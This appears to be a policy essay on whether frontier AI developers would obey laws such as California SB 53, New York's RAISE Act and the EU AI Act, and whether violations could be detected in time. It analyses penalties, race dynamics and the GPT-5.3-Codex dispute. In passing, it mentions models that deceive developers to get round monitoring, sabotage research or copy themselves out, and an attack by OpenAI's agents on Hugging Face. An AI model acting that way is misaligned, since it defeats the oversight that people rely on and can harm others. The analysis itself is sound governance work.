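# Would developers of transformative AI obey the law, and could violations be detected in time?

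## The objection that law would not stop a determined developer

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Older texts discuss much the same prospect as the "Singularity". Would-be regulators worry most about reaching it through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. In *Accelerating AI*, the law professor McGinnis (2010) argued that machines with a general human capacity for abstract thought would soon pass human ability, because the processes that created them could also improve them, and the machines could help by sharing information among themselves far better than people do.

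Developers make such systems in training runs, long computations in which a model learns from data or from trial and error. They usually measure a run's size in total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Some laws attach duties to any run above a compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second (an assumed round figure) and never sits idle would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days. The developer can then use the model inside the company, whether or not the public ever has access to it. This is called internal deployment. An intelligence explosion could take place entirely within it, with a company's models improving their own successors while customers still use last year's product.

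A legislature that wants to control transformative AI might require licences for large training runs, require tests before a model goes into use, or forbid some kinds of development outright. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that law also has to supply the institutions and procedures that such rules depend on, such as a registration regime for frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. An old objection to all of these proposals is that developers would ignore the law and nobody would find out until it was too late, so a register would include only the developers who were honest enough to sign up.

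People who make this objection tend to conflate two claims, that developers would disobey the law and that violations would be detected too late to matter. Either can be true without the other. A company might train a forbidden model and announce it the next morning because it expects the profit to exceed the fine, in which case the violation would be detected immediately. Or a developer might comply even though nobody could catch a violation, because compliance suits it. Something close to this happened when the United States gave up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. It did so largely out of self-interest, since such weapons take enormous effort to create but very little to copy, and developing them would have armed its enemies.

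Deliberate disobedience and late detection call for different remedies. Penalties, liability and public pressure can deter a developer from breaking the law, but they do not help inspectors find a violation in time.

### From Joy's relinquishment to the garage

That biological weapons example comes from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that could copy themselves beyond anyone's control. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

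Joy anticipated the enforcement problem. He wrote that verifying relinquishment would be "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one", and that its difficulty would be proportional to how hard it is to tell forbidden activity from legitimate activity. Nuclear technology had been fairly easy to verify because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separable and instruments can measure the radioactivity from a bomb test. The three technologies that worried Joy had no such dividing line, and companies rather than government laboratories were developing them. He therefore expected to need something like the regime for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering cyberspace as well as physical sites. It would also need new protection for trade secrets so that companies could tolerate the openness. He wanted scientists to swear a kind of Hippocratic oath and to blow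 the whistle on colleagues, even if doing so hurt them personally.

Joy's proposal is more a list of requirements than a design, and one passage in his Wired article undercuts his optimism. He thought a breakthrough in self-replicating machines might come suddenly, whereas the Manhattan Project ended in a large and difficult last step. If so, an inspector could watch a project for years, see nothing alarming, and then have very little time to act. His account of the Manhattan Project physicists also bears on whether developers would be willing to obey the law. The physicists had started work for fear of a German bomb, but they carried on after Germany's defeat, in Joy's reading mostly because of momentum, with the first test nearly at hand. Nobody at Los Alamos was breaking a law, but it is a fair example of able people continuing after their original reason had gone.

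The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that abandoning a broad field drives it underground, where the least responsible practitioners continue without ethics or regulation and end up with a monopoly on deadly expertise. He added that a government could not close nanotechnology like a single project, because it came from a drive toward miniaturisation throughout technology, and that giving up technological advance would be economic suicide for a person, a company or a nation. Kurzweil still saw a use for rules. He said that he and Joy differed over how broad relinquishment should be, and he favoured narrow prohibitions, such as a ban on devices that could replicate in a natural environment, together with regulatory oversight and computer-assisted police surveillance.

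Kurzweil offered computer viruses as reassurance, since defences had developed in response to them and the damage came to far less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. The comparison is weaker than he suggested, because computer viruses do their harm in many small incidents and defenders can learn from each one. A legal control on an intelligence explosion may have to work the first time. Kurzweil anticipated this objection, arguing that society would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. He is probably right, but an intense response after the event is no use if the event cannot be undone.

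Ten years later McGinnis applied the objection to AI, and his version is still the most complete. He argued that states would not give up AI unilaterally, because it brings military advantage. A treaty would face the same obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament, with Iran and North Korea as the current examples, and AI would be harder to verify than bombs. Nuclear weapons require a few known technologies, heavy infrastructure and the resources of a state, whereas strong AI could be reached by many routes, some of them still unknown. AI research, he wrote, "can be done in a garage", and institutions no richer than colleges were doing it. He also doubted that Joy's oath would work. Many scientists would refuse it because they did not share Joy's forecasts, governments would stop others from honouring it, and private industry would pay well for breaking it. Even those who took it sincerely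 would struggle to comply, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI. He thought a country would find it difficult to enforce a ban even against its own residents, and he preferred public funding for AI designed to be friendly to people.

The economist Miller (2012), in *Singularity Rising*, likewise held that AI is easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy replied in their survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (technical report 2013, journal publication 2015) that cutting-edge research needs large investments, which outsiders might detect. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability.)

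Events have so far supported the survey on this point. The leading models are now trained in data centres full of specialised chips, which would not fit in a garage and which few colleges could afford. McGinnis also had in mind a prohibition on *research*, which consists of thought, talk and small experiments, whereas most current proposals have a different target. A rule about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, for example, governs a physical process. McGinnis saw a difficulty for sincere scientists, who cannot tell which idea will prove dangerous. The rule removes much of that difficulty because they can count the operations in a training run.

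McGinnis's argument could regain its force, though, as hardware improves. He limited the claim about domestic bans to "current levels of technology", and in the same essay he forecast that computers would probably be a million times more powerful in thirty years. If hardware improves at anything like that rate, a computation that needs a data centre in one decade will fit into a modest office in a later one. Sotala and Yampolskiy's reply therefore holds only while dangerous work stays expensive, and nobody has shown how long that will be.

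### The motive to evade

None of this settles whether a company with a great deal to lose would break the law. The futurist David Wood, who supports strict controls, discusses the problem in Transpolitica's *Evolution and enforcement*, a chapter of his *Singularity Principles* for managing powerful technologies. He writes that some of the companies rushing ahead have huge financial motivations to evade legal restrictions. Investors have put money into each on the assumption that it will win and keep a decisive competitive advantage. These companies have reason to keep their plans secret, and they can use their budgets to buy the support of compliant politicians.

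Wood nevertheless wants a rule that development halts whenever a developer cannot meet the principles and something prevents it from fixing the problem. His model is the Toyota production line, where any worker who noticed a serious fault could pull a cord to stop production. Output fell at first, but quality and reliability later rose. The analogy shows that a firm can benefit from stopping itself, but Toyota kept the gains from doing so. A developer that halts for safety bears the whole burden of the delay, while everyone shares the benefit and a rival may take the lead. Wood concedes that some companies will see halting as a fundamental disadvantage, and that others will think their own product too special for the rules to apply.

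His answer is democratic politics, backed by legal penalties. American antitrust law from the 1890s onward cut down large combinations in railways, steel, tobacco and oil, and other statutes curbed unsafe food and fraudulent medicines. These cases are decent evidence that governments can change how rich and well-connected firms behave, but not that they can do it quickly, because a court can still end the harm done by an oil monopoly that survives another five years.

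In a companion chapter, Transpolitica's *Key success factors*, Wood argues that people comply more readily once they see that free-riders gain nothing and will be penalized. A company that would gladly obey may cheat if it suspects that its competitors are cheating undetected. Disobedience and late detection are separate parts of the objection, but poor detection can lead developers to break the law even if they originally had no wish to.

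### Four kinds of developer

Writers disagree about this objection in large part because they have different kinds of developer in mind, and the objection is stronger for some kinds than for others. McGinnis was thinking of rogue states and people working in garages, while Wood was thinking of corporations with plenty of investors' money.

A large company with its offices, staff and bank accounts in the country that made the law has the motives that Wood describes, and competition strengthens them. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already driving developers to cut corners. But such a company can hardly hide its existence, and it has plenty of assets that a court could seize. It can still hide how it uses a model internally or what its own tests found.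 The second claim, about late detection, therefore depends here on access to a known company, and Joy's whistleblowers are a serious part of the answer.

A company abroad can obey every law of its own country and still do what another country forbids, so the problem is the limited reach of the law rather than disobedience. The damage is partly indirect, since domestic firms will cite the foreign rival as a reason to relax the rules at home. Wood would start with a small group of countries, such as the G7, and expand from there, with members cutting off resources to violators anywhere. The success of this approach depends on whether the foreign company needs something the members control.

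The objection is strongest when the developer is a state working in secret. Domestic penalties do not deter a government that ordered the work itself, and it can forbid its scientists to talk. Detection then falls to foreign intelligence services, and several recent writers doubt that they can manage it. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, examines a proposal for states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and finds that it requires states to observe each other's progress more reliably than its proponents admit. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI with the Soviet atomic test in Kazakhstan in 1949, when British and American weather aircraft with special paper filters collected radioactive samples over the following days and weeks. AI progress leaves no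 such trace, and Washington's surprise at the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests that observers can misjudge even a rival that publishes its results.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, goes further and calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability and argues that states are really competing over industrial inputs. This is a good argument against trying to count "AIs", but a weaker one against monitoring in general, because some of those inputs are chips and power supplies, which inspectors or satellites have at least a chance of finding.

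The remaining case is the small clandestine group, the people in McGinnis's garage. They have already decided to disobey, so the first claim is true of them by definition, and fines mean little to people who don't expect to be caught. The threat they pose therefore depends on how much computation they need. With a hundred of the assumed chips from the earlier illustration, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than thirty years. Such a group is no threat at today's frontier unless it steals a finished model or finds a method that needs far less computation. In either case, it would not make the investments that Sotala and Yampolskiy hoped to detect.

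### The condition that enforcement has to meet

The aircraft over the Pacific in 1949 promptly detected the Soviet nuclear test, but by then the bomb already worked. To prevent harm, a violation must be detected and stopped within the response window, the time from the start of the violation to the point after which stopping it no longer prevents the harm. For an AI project, that point might come when a model has begun to improve its successors faster than anyone can follow, or when copies of it exist outside the developer's facilities. Its timing depends on the speed of the research and will vary between violations.

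Three delays have to fit inside the window. Someone able to act must learn of the violation, which takes the detection time. An authority must then decide that the evidence is good enough to act on, perhaps against a company with excellent lawyers or a state with an army. And somebody must actually halt the work. In symbols:

detection time + time to decide + time to stop < response window

The law can control a determined developer if detecting a violation, deciding what to do and stopping it together take less time than is available to respond. An excellent sensor is of little use if a court then takes a year to decide. Similarly, the power to cut off a developer's electricity within an hour does little for a regulator whose inspectors visit only once every eighteen months.

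## What the law requires, and whether its penalties give a reason to obey

No American state has passed the kind of research ban that Joy and McGinnis argued about. Frontier developers today face disclosure laws in three American states and a broader set of duties in the European Union. These laws define what counts as a violation, and their reporting deadlines determine how soon officials would ordinarily learn of a problem.

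The state laws all rely on a safety framework, a document in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. California's SB 53, the first of these laws, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to resemble California's law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

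The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on the European market and adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The compliance guide *EU AI Act* says this category begins at 10^25 FLOP. A company can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which turns the broad duties into specific reports. In the table below, the European incident deadlines come from *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, and the fines come from the European Commission's *Article 101*.

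| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only to "large" ones, with group revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same tests, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same tests | Providers of models on the EU market; extra duties for models with systemic risk |
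| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a transparency report with each new model; make no misleading statements about risk | Same, plus a disclosure statement renewed every two years | Same, plus a disclosure statement renewed every year | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure, report serious incidents |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
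| Reports on internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the state office | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the state agency | No separate report; under the Code, the report on each model covers its use in developing other models |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | None; the Code expects outside evaluators or a justification for doing without |
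| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the three state laws forbids building a model of a given capability. New York's and Illinois's come closest, since a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists only names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and neither Act lets officials reject it because the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. When New York opened its registration portal, The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against a company that failed to register.

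New York's RAISE Act was stronger when it became law in December 2025. It prohibited deployments that posed risks of critical harm, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes the threshold as an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The 2026 rewrite repealed that prohibition and left the penalties at a tenth of the $10 million and $30 million caps described in the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Even the repealed rule applied only to deployment, so a developer could have built the same model without deploying it. California had already weakened its approach with SB 53, which a State Assembly committee analysis describes as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

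### Gaps that matter for an intelligence explosion

The short reporting deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which all three states define narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts even without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. A model designing its own successor, on instructions and in full view of its developer, doesn't count.

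The reporting deadlines also start only once the developer is aware of an incident. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois run from when it has enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred. The deadlines therefore limit how long an honest developer may wait to report a known incident, but not how long an incident can go undetected when the developer hasn't noticed it or is hiding it.

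The summaries on internal use are more relevant, but the delay is longer. New York's current guidance, as the National Law Review describes it, gives developers 30 days after the end of each quarter to file. Officials might first read about an assessment made on 1 January at the end of April, roughly 120 days later. Developers must send a summary of "any assessment", so the state learns what a developer concluded about its own risks, but little about work it never assessed.

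Developers with less than $500 million in revenue must still publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but in all three Acts the million-dollar penalties apply only to *large* frontier developers. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and break the incident rule without facing those penalties. This is odd, because a company with no product to sell is one of the likelier places for a secret intelligence explosion. The New York and Illinois laws do not cover secret government projects, since both define a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental group.

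European law is less clear on internal use. According to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Act does not apply to models in research, development or prototyping before their release. There is also an exemption for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says it does not cover models with systemic risk. It is not obvious who would win a dispute over a company that never sells its best model and uses it only for AI research. The company could argue that the model is still in development, and the Commission could reply that a systemic-risk model at work in the company's own systems is already in service.

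The Code of Practice is more useful once a model reaches the market. Its signatories must tell the Commission's AI Office how they have used the model to develop other models, and how they plan to develop it further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. No American state requires disclosures as relevant as these. But the report isn't due until the model reaches the market, and by then the company may have used it internally for months.

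### Outcomes, proxies and procedures

A legislature that feared superintelligence could ban it outright. It could instead cap the computation in a training run, using the compute threshold as a proxy for danger. Or it could require a procedure, such as publishing a safety framework and following it, without limiting capability or computation. The three states chose a procedure, and they use the compute threshold only to decide who must follow it.

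An outcome ban targets the harm itself, so a developer can't avoid it by using a cleverer training method. But violations are hard to detect. The developer holds the model, chooses the tests that would show whether it is superintelligent, and sees the results. Even the developer may not know in advance what a training run will produce. Outsiders might learn of a violation only when the developer released the system or lost control of it, and with this particular ban, either could happen after the response window had ended. Courts would also have to define "superintelligent", and a company with a great deal at stake would contest every definition.

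A compute threshold is much easier to check, though still not easy. Both sides know what the number means before the run starts. Outsiders can't count a computer's operations directly, but chips, buildings and power supplies leave traces that set an upper limit. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds can work out how long they would need to reach the threshold, and can at least rule out a violation until then. California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, taking into account whether parties other than the developer can verify them.

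Any fixed threshold becomes a less accurate proxy as training methods improve. The states' way of counting computation leaves a second gap. Their total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but not the computation used to run a finished model. A company could have a hundred thousand copies of a model do AI research without adding to the legal total, until it trained a model on the results.

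Anyone can check whether a large developer has published a framework, as the procedural rules require, but almost nobody can check whether the developer follows it. For example, a developer could skip a test it promised to run before using a model internally, and nothing on its website would show this. Even when the facts are public, people may disagree about what a framework promised, as they did in the 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Developers also write their own frameworks and can loosen them, as long as they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days.

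Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor gets unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and reports whether the company has substantially complied. An audit makes it more likely that a skipped test will be discovered, but it doesn't establish that the tests the company did run were any good. Because the audits are annual, a violation could also go undetected for most of a year.

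The case for procedural rules is that a legislature can write them without knowing much in advance. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should start by requiring disclosure, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That seems right for most of what the companies do, but it leaves a gap for an intelligence explosion, because a developer could publish an honest framework, follow it fully and still build a dangerous system.

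### The price of a violation

Would a developer obey even these modest rules? The standard way to think about it comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), who in *Crime and Punishment* treated an offence as a choice under risk. Suppose a firm gains *g* by disobeying, the penalty is *F*, and *p* is the probability that the authorities detect the violation and collect. On money alone, the firm obeys when

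p × F > g

A large fine with a small chance of detection can therefore deter as well as a small fine with a large chance, at least for a firm that is indifferent to risk. Becker added that offenders who like risk respond more to a rise in the chance of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment's severity. Some founders of AI companies may well like risk.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. That is about $89,000 a minute. At that rate, the maximum RAISE penalty for a repeat violation, $3 million, equals about 34 minutes of revenue, and California's $1 million equals about 11 minutes. The penalty for failing to register in New York or Illinois, $1,000 a day, equals less than one second of each day's revenue.

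European fines are much larger. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of revenue, or $1.4 billion at the same run rate. If the chance of detection, *p*, is 20% (an assumed figure), the expected cost falls to 2.2 days of revenue, or about $280 million. That assumption isn't especially pessimistic, because *p* also depends on whether the Commission opens a case and proves that the breach was intentional or negligent. An even chance of learning of a violation, an even chance of opening a case and an 80% chance of proving it would together give 20%.

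For a fast-growing company, the maximum fine is an even smaller share of current revenue, because the Commission calculates it on turnover in the preceding financial year. If revenue had tripled since then, the maximum would be less than four days' revenue at the current rate. For a company with no revenue, the maximum is €15 million, which is small but more than it would face under the American states' main penalties.

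Becker's inequality compares the expected fine with the gain from the violation, not with the developer's revenue. A developer might skip a test that its framework promises, release a model a week early, and earn 5% more that week as a result. At annual revenue of $47 billion, it would gain about $45 million (ignoring costs). A $3 million penalty is smaller than that gain even if detection is certain. The maximum European fine would outweigh the gain if the chance of detection were above about 3%.

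| Illustration: gain of $45 million from skipping a test | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at 20% detection | Detection chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $0.2 million | Impossible for one violation |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | Impossible for one violation |
| European Union | $1.4 billion | $280 million | About 3% |

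The American penalties could be larger in practice, because none of the three statutes explains how to count violations. An attorney general might treat a skipped test, a misleading statement about it and a defective report as three separate violations. New York is also building some capacity to bring cases, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. But she would need to prove about sixteen violations for the penalties to reach $45 million.

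The state laws are still useful. Much of what they require is easy to meet, so companies gain little by disobeying. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A modest fine may be enough to make a company publish a document it already planned to publish, but it gives the company much less reason to follow that document once doing so becomes burdensome.

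### A developer that expects to win everything

Suppose a developer believes that breaking a rule raises its chance of building transformative AI first by one percentage point, and that coming first is worth $5 trillion. Both numbers are invented, but neither is extreme compared with what investors in these companies hope for. The expected gain from breaking the rule is $50 billion. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $250 billion to deter the developer, which is about 180 times the maximum European fine in the example and more than five years of revenue. No legislature has proposed a penalty close to that size, and increasing a fine beyond what would bankrupt the company adds no deterrence because the company cannot pay more than it has.

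A worse problem than the size of the fine is that Becker's model assumes a state will still exist after the offence that can catch the offender and collect. A developer that expects superintelligence to put it beyond the reach of any government will ignore the threat of a later fine, and if the project ends in catastrophe, there may be no state left to impose one. Raising *F* does not help in either case. Detection would help if it came before the project succeeded and the state had the power to stop it.

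*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple model to examine how far such a prize would push people to take risks. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

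Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a margin *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just below s − d and win, which is worth about s − d. It accepts defeat as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which works out as s ≤ d/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without inviting the laggard to overtake, so it settles at

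s = d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Armstrong and his co-authors found that additional teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also increased when teams knew more about their own and each other's capabilities.

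The model has no fines, but one can be added as an illustration. Suppose a laggard that cuts safety to overtake the leader expects a penalty worth *k*, measured as a share of the prize. The leader can then maintain safety of (d + k)/e. If the prize is $5 trillion and the expected penalty is the $280 million from the European example, *k* is about 0.00006 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.4001. On these assumptions, a penalty that looks large next to a company's revenue hardly affects the race.

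The model's assumptions are open to question. It rewards only the winner, whereas several AI companies now sell competing products. It assumes that safety work only slows teams down, although a reliable AI system may be easier to sell. The teams know exactly how much danger each choice creates, while real developers disagree about it, and a company that thinks disaster very unlikely will take more risk than the model predicts. The model also leaves out binding agreements and government. The result is best read as a description of what happens if the law has no effect and the winner takes everything.

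Monitoring could do harm if it revealed *capability*, because in the model a team that knows its rival is close behind has reason to cut corners. But monitoring that let each team confirm that the others were keeping to an agreed level of *safety* would allow the binding agreement that the model leaves out. A regulator might therefore do well to keep capability results confidential and publish whether each developer has complied.

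### Reasons to obey besides the fine

The main penalties in the table fall on companies, not on the executives who decide whether to break the law. An executive may treat a company's fine as a business expense, but not a prison sentence. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American executive who wilfully certifies false accounts risks up to twenty years in prison. None of the three state AI laws has a similar rule. In Illinois the lead auditor has to sign the audit report, but no executive has to certify that the company followed its framework. Personal liability would make breaking the law much less attractive to people who expect only part of the gain, as nearly everyone at a large company does, but it would do little to deter a founder who is convinced of success.

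Court orders can also deter a company that would accept a capped fine. A company that defies an injunction is in contempt, and a judge can jail the people responsible or keep adding penalties until the company complies. SB 53 mentions injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation, so an order to halt work on a model would need some other legal basis.

Frontier developers depend unusually heavily on investors' money, scarce staff, and customers who trust them with confidential data, and they could lose some of each if a violation were proven. These losses may well exceed a $3 million fine, because a single cancelled contract can be worth more than that. How much this deters developers varies, though. Wood's point about investors applies here, because if they have paid for a decisive lead, some of them will forgive a violation that brings it closer.

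Employees probably matter most, because a large violation takes many people and some of them may object. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report violations. California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require anonymous internal reporting with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as an Illinois improvement on California. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The threat to a company's reputation also depends on employees reporting violations, because the public cannot punish a company for something it never hears about.

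Many people obey laws they could safely break. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed residents of Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that those who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to comply, even after he allowed for the perceived risk of punishment. He studied individuals and everyday offences such as speeding and shoplifting, so his finding is weak evidence about a company with billions at stake. Still, companies consist of individuals, and their engineers and lawyers are more likely to insist on obeying a rule that they consider sensible and that binds their competitors too than one that sets an arbitrary threshold or exempts a rival.

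Lastly, the cost of obeying may fall. The National Law Review's recommended preparations for RAISE include an inventory of publications, a calendar of filings and a file of evidence for each public statement. AI systems can already do much of this work. Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in machine-readable form to make claims about models easier to verify, which should help regulators check those claims with software.

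Automating compliance paperwork reduces what a developer gains by neglecting it, which is *g* in Becker's model. Suppose the paperwork costs $5 million a year, and neglecting it carries a 20% chance of a $3 million fine, an expected penalty of $600,000. On money alone, the developer would rather risk the fine. If software cuts the cost of the paperwork to $500,000, the same expected penalty is enough to make complying the less expensive choice. But the saving applies only to paperwork. Software can assemble the record of a safety test in minutes, but it cannot remove the cost of holding back a valuable model when the test goes badly. It also makes convincing false records easier to produce, and a developer might well use the model under assessment to write the summary that goes to the state.

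## How AI developers have treated rules so far

Becker's inequality describes what a company would do if it cared only about money and knew the odds. There is now some evidence of what AI companies actually do. They have operated under voluntary promises for about three years, under frontier statutes for less than one, and under ordinary laws on pollution and copyright for longer than either.

AI developers' conduct towards rules falls into four kinds. A developer complies when it does what a rule requires, even to its own disadvantage. It interprets a rule in its own interest when the wording is ambiguous and it chooses, perhaps sincerely, the reading that lets it carry on. It breaches a rule openly when no plausible reading permits what it does and it makes little effort to hide the violation. It conceals its conduct when it hides the facts others would need to judge whether it complied.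 Better drafting can address self-serving interpretation but not concealment, which only detection can address.

The public record is a biased sample of all this. Compliance rarely makes the news, and successful concealment never does.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, about five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI rated it "High" for cybersecurity, the first time it had treated a launch that way. A model at this level removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, and it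 completed 80% of the attack scenarios in simulated networks, against 53% for its predecessor. Because OpenAI could not rule out the High level, it assumed the model had reached it. On this point, the company complied fairly strictly with its own rules.

The rating triggered duties under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For a model with High cyber capability, the framework requires strong security, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and the misalignment safeguards are supposed to stop it from deceiving staff, sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. OpenAI described its misuse safeguards at length. It had been monitoring staff use of Codex for five months, but the monitoring system examined the model's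 activity only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal report the framework requires on misalignment safeguards.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had therefore broken its own framework and, by doing so, violated SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the allegation five days after the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the company had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, so in OpenAI's view the safeguards were not required. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group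 Encode, responded that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The text supports the critics' reading, though not overwhelmingly. The framework lists risks in one column of a table and the required safeguards in the next. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment at High cyber capability, without any condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column, which explains how an autonomous model with hacking skills might defeat OpenAI's monitoring. One can argue, as OpenAI in effect did, that a safeguard is needed only where the matching risk exists. But another table in the framework already proposes a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category, so the cyber entry would add very little if it also depended on autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside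 commentary from April 2025, interpreted the cyber entry the way the Midas Project later did, though with the qualifier "probably" and before any model was in dispute.

Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company handled doubt inconsistently. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgment of internal experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, objected that a developer which cannot rule out High autonomy should treat the model as having it. OpenAI had done this for cybersecurity but not for autonomy, and only the autonomy rating would have restricted its own use of the model.

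A representative of the California Attorney General told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. In late September, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI, but the announcement concerned the company's cybersecurity incidents, mainly the July attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and did not mention GPT-5.3-Codex. The claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 in February therefore remains an allegation. The public evidence best supports describing OpenAI's conduct as self-serving interpretation.

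Outsiders detected the problem within days, but the time to decide has been at least as long as the model's commercial life. By August, OpenAI was already dealing with a much more capable model, Astra. The quick detection was possible only because OpenAI had published the rating, the disputed interpretation and the limits of its monitoring in the same document. Mowshowitz concluded from this that the law punishes a developer for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. He also thought the possible fines were too small to justify delaying the release by even a day.

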